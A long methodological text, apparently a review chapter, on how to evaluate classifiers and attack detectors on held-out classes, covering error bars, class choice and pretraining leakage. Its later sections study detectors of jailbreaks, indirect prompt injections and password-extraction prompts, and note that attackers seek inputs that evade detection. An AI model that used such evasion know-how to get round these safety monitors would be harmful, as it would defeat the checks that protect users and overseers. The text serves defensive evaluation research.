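| CIFAR-10 class | Two-way classifier, class held out | CLIP, class held out | CLIP, only this class normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| Automobile | 0.903 | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Bird | 0.860 | 0.935 | 0.974 |
| Cat | 0.841 | 0.905 | 0.970 |
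| Deer | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.981 |
| Dog | 0.846 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| Frog | 0.864 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| Horse | 0.882 | 0.934 | 0.990 |
| Ship | 0.920 | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| Truck | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.993 |
| Average | 0.866 | 0.922 | 0.985 |

The two-way classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.77 for deer to 0.92 for ships. Liznerski and colleagues trained it only twice per class, but the standard deviation between runs was never much above 0.005, so training noise doesn't explain the range. Deer were also the hardest class and ships the easiest for six of the seven methods. The seventh trained without outside images and was close to chance on average.

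The choice of held-out class affected scores more than the choice among similar methods. On ImageNet-30, the two-way classifier scored 0.813 when the held-out class was parking meters and 0.950 when it was strawberries, with an average of 0.882. Four methods that trained from scratch with the same outside images had averages between 0.842 and 0.866, a much narrower range.

Similarity between classes explains some of this pattern. Cats and dogs resemble each other, and both were harder than average. CLIP did worse on trucks than on any other class except deer, presumably because "a photo of a automobile" fits many trucks well. But the two-way classifier did better than average on both trucks and automobiles. It also did much better on horses than on deer, which resemblance between the two can't explain because it is symmetric. Similarity between pairs of classes is therefore not enough to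 predict the scores.

How similar two images look to a person may also differ from how similar they are in the network's features. Vaze and colleagues tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 with two kinds of unfamiliar input, photographs from CIFAR-10 and random noise. Noise looks nothing like a photograph of an animal, but it was harder to reject, with an AUROC of 0.735 compared with 0.777 for the photographs. Noise was also harder to reject with a stronger network.

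### Training on one class and rejecting the rest

One-versus-rest is the standard design in anomaly detection, and its scores are usually higher than those from holding out one class. The two-way classifier's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.961 with one-versus-rest and 0.866 with one class held out. On ImageNet-30, the figures were 0.977 and 0.882.

A single class varies less than a mixture of nine or 29 classes, so it is easier to separate from everything else. Liznerski and colleagues also found that the detectors needed more outside images to do well when many classes were normal.

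A one-versus-rest score also averages over all the anomalous classes, which can hide poor performance on a class that resembles the normal one. Suppose dogs are normal and a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 against cats and 0.98 against each of the other eight classes. The reported average is 0.96, so someone who needs to keep cats out of a collection of dog pictures could not tell from it that the detector is worse at detecting cats.

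The two designs can give very different results for the same class. CLIP's AUROC for deer was 0.981 when deer was the only normal class, close to the average for that design, but 0.795 when deer was held out and the other nine classes were normal. A detector's success with one normal class is therefore weak evidence that it can detect a new class among many known ones.

### What counts as one class?

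Similarity also depends on how specific the dataset's labels are. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, then shown a poodle and a Sphynx cat. The classifier should reject both animals as new if the classes are breeds, but accept both if the classes are dogs and cats. The training pictures could be identical in the two cases, so the classifier cannot determine which answer the tester wants.

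Training on more classes makes it clearer which differences are meant to separate them. If the training set has labels for 100 bird species, those labels are good evidence that the network should separate birds by species and not by pose, lighting, age or sex. This is one reason Vaze and colleagues prefer datasets of birds, cars and aircraft to small mixed collections such as CIFAR-10.

How finely the labels divide the classes limits how different a held-out class can be from its nearest known relative. If a tester holds out only the Airbus A330-200, the A330-300 may remain in training, but if the tester holds out every Airbus, the nearest relative is an aircraft from another manufacturer. Finer labels usually make the test harder for a classifier that must reject unknown classes, but easier for an attack detector, because close relatives of the held-out attack stay in the training data.

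Research on iris scanners has used both fine and coarse labels. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) describes an experiment that left out one type of patterned contact lens at a time, so the detector still trained on other patterned lenses. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) groups all patterned lenses from several datasets into one category and all paper prints into another.

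Boyd and colleagues point out that many papers claim a detector generalises because it trained on one kind of patterned lens and caught another kind from a different source. That shows it can handle a new version of a known attack. When they removed all patterned lenses from training, the detectors mostly failed. Both tests are useful, since a new lens design is probably a more common problem than an entirely new kind of attack, but a detector's score on the first is weak evidence of how it will do on the second.

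Some inputs belong to two types. A paper printout of an eye wearing a patterned contact lens shows both the printer's dots and the lens pattern. If a tester holds out contact lenses but leaves these printouts in training, the detector can still learn the lens pattern from them. Likewise, if the tester holds out ordinary printouts, the detector can still learn the printer's dots. A strict rule is to remove printouts of lenses from training whenever either type is held out.

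The rule need not apply in reverse. Holding out only the printed lenses tests whether a detector recognises a new combination of two familiar attacks. These were the easiest type in the 2026 test by Dowling and colleagues, with a miss rate of 23%, but D-NetPAD2 missed 98% of them in the earlier test. A detector can therefore fail on a new attack even when a person would recognise both of its parts.

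Overlapping types are common outside biometrics too. A tester who holds out "impersonation" from a moderation system's training data must decide whether to keep messages labelled "fraud" in which the sender pretends to be a bank. With those messages included, the evaluation tests whether the system can apply a new label to partly familiar material, whereas removing them tests whether it can recognise impersonation without having seen any. The tester should decide this before training and report the rule, because readers can't tell from the name of the held-out class alone which examples remained.

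### Choosing the held-out classes

The most common approach is to choose at random. Schlachter and colleagues, for example, picked six of the ten classes as known and repeated the experiment with five random choices. Dhifli and Diallo drew random combinations in the same spirit. With enough draws, the average estimates how well a method handles a typical class from the dataset. It is a reasonable guide to new classes in general if they resemble the known ones about as much as the dataset's classes resemble each other. Averages still hide classes like deer, though, and a few draws may miss the hardest pairings. (Holding out every class in turn avoids the luck of the draw but can still miss pairings that appear only when several classes are left out together.)

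Choosing held-out classes by their order in the dataset, rather than at random, can make them systematically different from the known classes. Huang and colleagues used the first 100 ImageNet classes as known and the other 900 as unknown. In the dataset's usual order, the first 100 are all animals, including fish, birds and snakes, while most of the rest are not. An ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.910 in this test. A random choice of 100 known classes would mix animals with objects and might give a quite different result.

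Choosing held-out classes by difficulty, as in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, gives a range of scores instead of an average. This is useful for testers who want to know how a system fails or who need a test that can still distinguish between good methods. However, the hard bird classes come from the most difficult of a million candidate splits, so the score of 0.793 on them doesn't estimate performance on a typical new species.

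Testers should also measure difficulty using something independent of the classifiers under test, such as attributes or a tree of categories. If a tester picks the classes on which one classifier failed, another classifier with just as many weaknesses could look better because its weaknesses are on other classes.

In image recognition, the hard split contains the classes most similar to known ones. But a new attack very similar to a known one is usually easy to detect, so a hard split for an attack detector would contain attacks that are unlike the known attacks and close to the harmless inputs. Someone trying to get past the detector would look for the same kind of attack.

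A third option is to train on the types that existed before a certain date and hold out those that appeared later. This comes closest to how detectors of malware or machine-written text are used, since they have to deal with next year's types using this year's data. Holding out each type in turn ignores dates, so it may test on an old malware family after training on a newer one derived from it. The old family is then easier to recognise than it was when it first appeared.

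A single split by date tests the detector only on types that appeared in one period, and those types may have been unusually easy or hard to detect. To reduce this problem, a tester can move the date forward in steps, retrain the detector each time and test it on the next types to appear. Each step should use only the labels available at the time, since analysts sometimes identify a new type months after its first attack.

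## How many held-out classes are enough?

A leave-one-class-out test on ten classes with 1,000 pictures each gives 10,000 answers but covers only ten new classes. The sample size for a claim about how the classifier handles new classes in general is therefore ten. Another 1,000 pictures of deer would make the score for deer more precise but wouldn't show how the classifier does on other new animals.

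The same problem comes up in language model tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares two ways of calculating the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages. On a second reading test, with about three questions per passage instead of 16, the correction added only 10%. Held-out classes often have hundreds of images each, so treating images from the same class as independent can understate the standard error by much more.

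### The standard error of an average over classes

Suppose a tester holds out K classes with n images each. The average score may be wrong because the tester happened to pick easy or hard classes, or because they happened to pick easy or hard images within each class. If the classes are independent, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

variance of the average = B / K + W / (K × n)

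B is the variance between the true scores of the held-out classes, which comes largely from differences in how much they resemble the known classes. W is the variance between images of the same class. Testing more images per class reduces only the term containing W.

For example, say a classifier rejects 70% of new images on average, and this rate varies between classes with a standard deviation of 25 points. B is then 0.25², or 0.0625. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.1475 for W. With ten held-out classes, the standard errors are:

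| Images per class | Standard error, ignoring classes | Standard error, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 7.9 points |

The standard error stays at about 8 points however many images each class has. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 52% to 88%. Narrowing it to 10 points either side takes about 25 classes, and 5 points takes nearly 100.

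Survey researchers express the same correction as a "design effect", the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of results per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. In the example, ρ is B / (B + W), or 0.30. With 100 images per class, the design effect is about 30, so the tester learns as much about new classes from the 1,000 images as from 33 images that each come from a different class.

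The tester can estimate the standard error of the average score without estimating B and W separately, by calculating one score per class and dividing the standard deviation of those scores by √K. For the two-way classifier that Liznerski and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the ten AUROCs have an average of 0.866 and a standard deviation of 0.042, so the standard error of the average is 0.013.

### Folds share their training classes

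Even this calculation is probably too optimistic, because it treats the folds as independent. When a tester holds out each of ten classes in turn, any two folds share eight of their nine training classes, so an odd or badly labelled class will affect almost every fold. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also make the folds dependent, because each makes the other harder to reject and so both tend to have low scores. In the example above, a correlation of only 0.1 between folds would raise the standard error from 8 to 11 points.

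The seizure test shows how much the training classes can matter. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues held out each of four common seizure types, and also tested every classifier on the same four rare types, which were never in the training data. The AUROC for the rare types was as high as 0.78 when the classifier had trained without generalised non-specific seizures, but between 0.48 and 0.55 when it had trained without tonic-clonic ones. Some of this difference may be noise, because the researchers randomly divided the patients only three times. They declined to rank the best scoring rules because the rules differed by about as much as their results varied between those divisions.

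Ordinary cross-validation has a similar problem. *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* (2021) cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that a single run can't give an unbiased estimate of its own variance. In its example, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow by a factor of 1.6. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 1,833 datasets, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) attributes the shared error to reusing one dataset and calls it irreducible. These tests didn't hold out classes, so their results suggest the direction of the error in a leave-one-class-out test but not its size.

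Standard errors that correct for clustering are also less reliable when there are few classes. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum is about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. For small clustered samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

### Comparing two methods takes fewer classes

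Ten classes can be enough to show that one method is better than another, even if they are too few to measure how good either one is. In the CIFAR-10 test, CLIP's average AUROC was 0.056 higher than the two-way classifier's. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, this difference would have a standard error of 0.021. The actual standard error is smaller because both methods do badly on deer and well on ships, so most of the variation from the choice of classes cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

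Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item in such cases. Subtracting them class by class shows that CLIP is ahead on all ten classes, by 0.008 (trucks) to 0.083 (airplanes), and reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.007. This is strong evidence that CLIP is better on classes like these, but its margin on any single new class is much less certain.

### How often does the best method come first?

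Most papers on rejection compare methods over a few random class splits. Kirchheim and colleagues measured how much chance affects which method wins. They first trained a network 100 times on each of five class splits of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each run used a different random seed, which determined the training images, their order and the network's starting values. The AUROC of the softmax baseline differed between splits, as expected, but it also varied considerably between runs on the same split.

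They then ran five rejection methods on colour image datasets, with 1,000 simulated splits for each method and dataset. To imitate a typical published comparison, they drew five of these results per method, averaged them and recorded which method came first. They repeated this 10,000 times.

Five splits are not enough to identify the best method reliably, because different sets of five can produce different winners. ODIN was usually the most likely to win, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, with a measure based on precision and recall, each of the five methods, including the baseline, won more than 15% of the time. Picking a winner at random would give each of them 20%.

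The researchers also counted how many splits Welch's t-test, a standard significance test, needed to tell two methods apart. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairings of methods, out of 40 if all ten pairs are counted on each of four colour datasets. For some pairings, even 1,000 splits were not enough.

Published comparisons may be somewhat more reliable than this suggests. Welch's test treats the two methods' scores as independent, but a paper that runs every method on the same splits can compare them split by split, as with CLIP. If two methods can't be distinguished even with 1,000 splits, the difference is probably too small to matter when choosing between them. Still, a paper that ranks methods by their averages over five splits, without a paired comparison, gives little reason to trust the order of the top few.

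### The Monte Carlo remedy and its limit

Kirchheim and colleagues propose treating the score as a random quantity and estimating its expected value:

expected score ≈ (score with seed 1 + … + score with seed N) / N

Each seed gives a new class split and a newly trained network. The usual procedure runs a fixed number of seeds, N = 5. Here the tester instead keeps adding seeds until the estimate is precise enough or a significance test finds a difference between the methods, so the number of seeds depends on the observed variation.

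Averaging over N random splits reduces the effect of luck in the choice of splits and in training, but it doesn't add any classes. CIFAR-10 has only 210 ways to choose six known classes out of ten, so 1,000 random splits must repeat some. As N grows, the error bar shrinks towards zero, but it describes the average over those ten classes, which are still a sample of only ten for predicting performance on an eleventh. A tester should therefore report both N and the number of distinct classes, because "1,000 splits" sounds like far more evidence about new classes than it is.

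### Recent practice

Despite the warning, recent papers still use about five splits. In 2026, van den Bergh and colleagues averaged their small-benchmark results over five trials, using an earlier paper's class splits to keep the scores comparable. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) makes a random half of the classes unknown and averages five runs. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) averages four splits, also following earlier work. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses ten random splits, but they all divide the same ten gases.

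Reusing earlier splits allows paired comparisons between papers, but it can also lead a field to prefer methods that happen to suit the same five draws.

Five splits can be enough if each contains many new classes. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* uses five partitions of 249 animals, each of which reserves 75 animals for the final test of rejection. It computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples animals instead of photographs. Each of the 2,000 rounds draws animals at random with replacement, keeps all the photographs of each one and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. One system correctly named 93.6% of animals on file at the strictest threshold, with an interval of 92.2% to 95.8%. All the animals came from one herd, so the interval doesn't account for differences between farms.

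### No failures in seven classes

Instead of an average, a tester may want to know what share of new classes would defeat the system. "Fail" needs a definition fixed before the test, such as missing more than 10% of the attacks in a class. If a share p of all classes would fail, the chance that K randomly drawn classes all pass is (1 − p)^K. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

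p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Held-out classes, none failing | Share of classes that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 94 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a classifier caught all seven held-out attack types, the number in the iris tests, that result would still be consistent with it missing up to 35% of all attack types. A single failure among the seven would raise that limit to 52%. With 94 held-out classes, the number of algorithms in the malware test, the limit for a perfect record would be 3%. Neither test came close to a perfect record.

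The detector of prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions performed nearly perfectly, but it was tested on only four attack families. Even with four successes, it could still fail on half of all such families.

### Are held-out classes a random sample?

The limits in the table assume that the held-out classes are a random draw from all the classes the system could meet. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, explain why some such assumption is unavoidable. Without one, the classes already tested might all be easy to tell apart and the new ones almost impossible, or the reverse, so results on the first set couldn't limit results on the second. Their method for predicting accuracy with more classes requires "exchangeable" sampling, meaning that the order in which classes turn up carries no information about how hard they are. They note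 that many real problems violate this assumption, for instance when the classes form a hierarchy.

In *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017), the same researchers accept that random sampling is only an approximation, because people usually choose at least some of the classes by hand. For example, the categories in the Caltech-256 image collection started as keywords proposed by students.

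A change in the mix of classes can also do harm when no single class is unusual. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, consider a system that checks whether two pictures show the same person, so each person is a class. Suppose 80% of the people in the training data are blond, but only 10% of the people the system is later used on. In their mathematical model, training can favour features that distinguish members of the majority type from one another over features that do so for the minority.

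Suppose such a system is right 90% of the time for blond people and 40% for everyone else (these numbers are invented). Its average accuracy is 80% with the training mix and 45% with the mix in use. Holding out more people from the original collection would only make the 80% estimate more precise. A tester who knows which attribute will shift can report accuracy separately for the two groups and reweight the results to match the new mix. Slavutsky and Benjamini study the harder case, where nobody knows the attribute in advance.

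The seizure data allow a small check on the assumption, because the types held out in turn had to be common enough to train on, while the other four were too rare. The average AUROC was 0.57 for the held-out types and 0.62 for the rare ones, so the held-out types were slightly harder to detect. However, the researchers can't rule out that the classifier was partly reacting to new patients.

There is less reason for optimism about attacks, because attackers choose methods they expect to work. New attacks are therefore likely to be harder to detect than a random sample of old ones. Known attacks are also often related to each other. Two of the 94 malware algorithms, vidro and oderoor, generate many of the same addresses, so they hardly count as two independent trials. If the 94 algorithms were equivalent to only 40 independent ones, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures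 would be 7% instead of 3%. The figures in the table are best read as the minimum uncertainty a tester should report.

### The average, the worst class and the full list

An average over classes is the natural summary if new classes arrive more or less at random and successes on some can make up for errors on others. If an opponent can look for the class with the highest miss rate and use only that one, the average is a poor guide to the system's performance, and it seems better to report the result for the worst class.

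However, the worst score is partly bad luck. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups of people exaggerate the true differences, most of all when some groups are small. One such measure is the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of exactly 20% on every attack type, and the tester has 25 examples of each. The highest measured miss rate will average about 33% among ten types and about 42% among 100. With 1,000 examples per type, the highest of ten would average about 22%.

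A thorough study that holds out many small classes will therefore tend to report a lower worst-class score than a careless study that holds out few. One remedy is to collect new examples of the lowest-scoring class and test the classifier on them. If the low score was mostly bad luck, the new score should be higher.

Lum and colleagues show that the expected observed variance between groups is exactly the true variance between groups plus the average variance due to sampling. If the measured miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across classes and sampling alone would produce 8, the true standard deviation is √(100 − 64), or 6 points. This corrected figure describes how much classes differ. The standard error of the average miss rate should use the uncorrected 10 points, since sampling noise affects the average too.

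The full list of class scores is more useful than either summary. A reader can use it to calculate the average, find the worst class, count the classes that fail any chosen standard, reweight the classes to match a different mix, and compare another method class by class. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) notes that F1 scores averaged over five random splits can vary widely, and publishes the result for every split. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) publishes results for each of four splits of a bird dataset, so readers can check that its gains don't come from one lucky split. A list by split is less informative than a list by class, because a split's average can hide a class that always fails.

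A list of 94 classes may be too long for the main text of a paper, but it fits in an appendix or a data file. Each row should give the class's score and number of examples, so that readers can tell whether a low score might reflect a hard class or just a small sample. The main text can give the average score with its standard error, the number of classes averaged, and how many of them met the criterion set before the test.

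## Was the held-out class really unseen, and was anything else new?

The classifier in a leave-one-class-out test may already have learned from examples of the held-out class, often through a network that somebody else trained. The test data may also differ from the training data in other ways besides class, because researchers often get each class from a different camera, website or earlier study.

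Prior knowledge of the class usually makes the score too high, but other differences between the held-out class and the training data can make it too high or too low. If the pictures of the held-out class come from a different camera, a classifier may reject them because of the camera and look better at rejecting new classes than it is. A detector tested on a new attack from a new source may miss it because of the source, which would make the detector's ability to recognise new attacks look worse than it is.

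### Held-out classes in the pretraining data

Most image classifiers start from a network already trained on a large general collection, usually ImageNet, and the tester removes the held-out class only from the smaller dataset used afterwards. Xian and colleagues checked the standard split of the collection of 50 kinds of animal, which holds out ten. Six of the ten (chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus) were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes that the network had already been trained on.

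They found the same problem in three other datasets, made new splits without the overlap, and tested ten zero-shot methods on both the original and new splits. The accuracies below are averages over the ten methods.

| Dataset | Held-out classes in ImageNet, old split | Accuracy, old split | Accuracy, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6 of 10 | 70% | 54% |
| Birds | 1 of 50 | 48% | 47% |
| Scenes | 6 of 72 | 53% | 50% |
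| Small mixed collection | 7 of 12 | 33% | 33% |

Leakage probably explains much of the fall in accuracy for animals, since every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others. But the new split also tests different animals, which may be harder to classify. The small mixed collection had about as much overlap as the animals, yet its average accuracy hardly changed. A cleaner experiment would keep the held-out classes the same and pretrain the network once with them and once without.

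The overlap also affected which method looked best. On the old animal split, a method called ALE scored highest, with 78.6%. On the new split, ALE fell to 59.9% and another method, SJE, scored highest, with 65.6%.

Vaze and colleagues met the same problem in their ImageNet test. A vision transformer was better at rejecting new classes than its accuracy on the known ones would suggest, and it had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that included categories from the held-out splits. For their bird, car and aircraft tests, they avoided ImageNet because it contains overlapping classes. They pretrained instead on Places, a collection of scene photographs, without using its labels. This pretraining included no labels for the held-out classes, but the street and airport scenes presumably still show some of the held-out cars and aircraft.

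Comparing class names doesn't find all the overlap. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) gives the example of "typing", a class in one video collection, and "using computer", a class in the collection researchers use for pretraining. The names share no words, but the videos show much the same thing. The paper therefore compares the videos as well as the names, and removes any test class that is too similar to a pretraining class in either respect.

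### What can "unseen" mean for a large pretrained model?

CLIP's pretraining data must have included many pictures of deer, so holding deer out of CIFAR-10 doesn't make the class new to CLIP. When a paper calls a class "unseen" by such a model, it may mean that no example was in the pretraining data, that no labelled example was in the data for the task, or only that the class name was missing from the list of known labels. The first claim is the strongest, and testers can rarely check it.

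*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) measured how accuracy changes when the test images themselves are in the pretraining data. It tested OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, on ImageNet images without further training. For one kind of leak, accuracy was 12.8 points higher on the leaked images than on a random sample, and 14.1 points higher than on images that had not leaked. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because images that people copy around the web may also be clearer or more typical.

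Removing a class from a later stage of training does not remove what the model learned about it earlier. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes an attempt to hide concepts such as "zebra", "pizza" and "toothbrush" from LLaVA, which attaches an image network to a language model. The experimenters deleted from the fine-tuning data any image-text pair whose text named a concept or whose image probably showed it. After training, the language model on its own still recognised the concepts. According to the paper, other, less direct leaks may have raised the large model's scores.

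Another approach is to test what each model can recognise, regardless of its training data. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, collected pictures for 560 phrases, including fictional objects and things that have changed over time. They counted a picture as recognised if its match to its phrase reached a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each model, so that only about 5% of 2,000 ordinary background pictures reached it for any phrase. Across 37 models, the share of pictures recognised ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, so a concept that is new to one model can be familiar to another.

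This is a useful measure of what a model can do, but a poor test of whether a concept was in its training data, because a model can fail on concepts it was trained on. It can also fail because the picture is bad. Many of the pictures came from web searches, which return some wrong ones.

Release dates give firmer evidence that a class was unseen. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) used the language model Llama 3.1 to look for attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The model's training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so the model can't have memorised its tasks or attack templates, though it may still have read about similar attacks. For most purposes, "released after the training data end" is the strongest claim about novelty that a tester can support without access to the data.

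### Tuning on the held-out class

A class left out of the training data can still affect the result if it is used to choose the method's settings. Xian and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result of 76.3% on the held-out animals. They got 64.9% when they chose the settings on a separate group of classes, and 73.8% when they chose them on the held-out animals themselves. Using the held-out animals to choose settings therefore added 8.9 points, even though no pictures of them were in the training data.

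The threshold is a setting too. *Gate AI* (2026) lists tuning it separately for each dataset as one of two systematic weaknesses in published tests of prompt-attack detectors, and applies a single threshold to all 16 of its datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets they had not been trained on. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another, and using the default of 0.5 instead of the best value lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset. A tester who picked the best threshold for each held-out dataset would credit those 17 points to the detector, but nobody could pick that threshold in deployment without labelled examples of the new attack.

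Fomin's own study has a milder case. The detectors use a language model's internal features, and for three of the four language models Fomin reports the layer that scored best on held-out data. With the fourth, Llama 3.1, overall accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions tried, so this choice can change accuracy by several points. Choosing the best layer this way raises the held-out scores. The paper's main claim is that these scores are much lower than ordinary ones, so the real gap may be a little wider than reported.

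### When each class has its own source

The same study has the most thorough measurements of what goes wrong when something besides the class is also new. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (tricks such as role-play meant to get round a model's safety training), indirect prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model reads) and attempts to extract a secret. The harmless ones include general questions and Enron company emails.

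Each dataset has its own surface features. Every prompt in Mosscap, for instance, comes with the same instruction to guard the same password. A classifier could catch every attack in Mosscap by recognizing that instruction, without learning anything about how people try to extract passwords.

Fomin ran each prompt through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, recorded 4,096 features from the last layer at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear classifier on them to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time, after merging two that shared a password instruction, and the AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. The chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

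Results were similar with other language models. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 with Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), and from 0.998 to 0.829 with the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 (2 billion).

Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy with and without other prompts from the same source in training. (The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little.)

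| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Company emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
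| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

After the merger, six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones and six contain both. If a dataset has a single label, recognising the source is enough to label its prompts correctly. To test how easy that is, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets.

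That figure is for features that a program called a sparse autoencoder had converted into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, that people can interpret more easily. On the original features, which the main detector used, the accuracy was 89.1%. Both versions contained information about the source, but this doesn't prove that the detector relied on it.

Fomin looked for more direct evidence in the detector's weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, and the "retention" of feature j is

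r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A feature has a retention of 3% if its weight is 2.0 when every dataset is in training and 0.06 when one is left out. Its value to the detector came almost entirely from the omitted dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below one half. But deleting all the features identified this way changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated for their removal, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

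Single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. On five of the datasets with both labels, where knowing the source isn't enough to determine the label, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out. One possible reason is that "malicious" isn't defined the same way in every dataset. One team might have labelled a prompt as an attack when another would have labelled it harmless, and no detector could learn the second team's rule from the first team's examples.

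### Holding out a dataset or a whole category

When Fomin holds out one dataset, other datasets with the same kind of attack usually stay in training. The source is new but the class is not, much as in the iris test on new sources. To make the class new as well, Fomin also held out whole categories:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
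| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are more similar to each other in the model's features than to other datasets, with an average similarity of 0.625 compared with 0.550. The detector can therefore learn about one from the other unless both are held out.

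Training on one dataset of indirect injections helps less with detecting those in another. One dataset has instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, another has them in the results of an agent's tool calls, and the third consists of emails from a hacking contest. Accuracy on the contest emails even rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets were also left out of training. When the source was new, training on other indirect injections made almost no difference.

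The small change for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. The category contains two datasets, but at least two of the mixed datasets, Jayavibhav and Qualifire, also contain jailbreaks and don't belong to any of the four categories. If those mixed datasets stayed in training, as the list of categories suggests, the class was never really held out, because the detector was trained on jailbreaks in both columns.

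Detection rates can also differ more between datasets in the same category than between categories. When each dataset was held out separately, the detector caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a gap of 48 points. The gap was 36 points within indirect injections and 23 within jailbreaks. The average for harmful requests, about 70%, is far from the rate for either dataset, and a tester who had only one of them would have drawn a very different conclusion about the category.

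Fomin attributes much of this to formatting, style and structure, but there are other possible explanations. Some HarmBench requests come with a passage of context, which may make them harder to judge. The result also depends on where the detector reads the features. When it read them a few tokens (word fragments) later in the prompt, it caught 65.0% of HarmBench instead of 42.8%. AdvBench, which appeared in 2023, may also have been in Llama 3.1's training data, whereas HarmBench came out after that data ends. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

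### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its data. Six used Llama 3.1, and the last in the table used Gemma 3. The second column gives the overall change, in percentage points, when a dataset is held out.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Learn features from which a second classifier can't name the dataset | +0.4 |
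| Delete the 16 directions in the features that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with milder weights | −0.5 |
| Give every attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Delete 22 features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, though the changes appear to be in accuracy, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The first remedy was also unstable, and Fomin acknowledges that better settings for it may exist.

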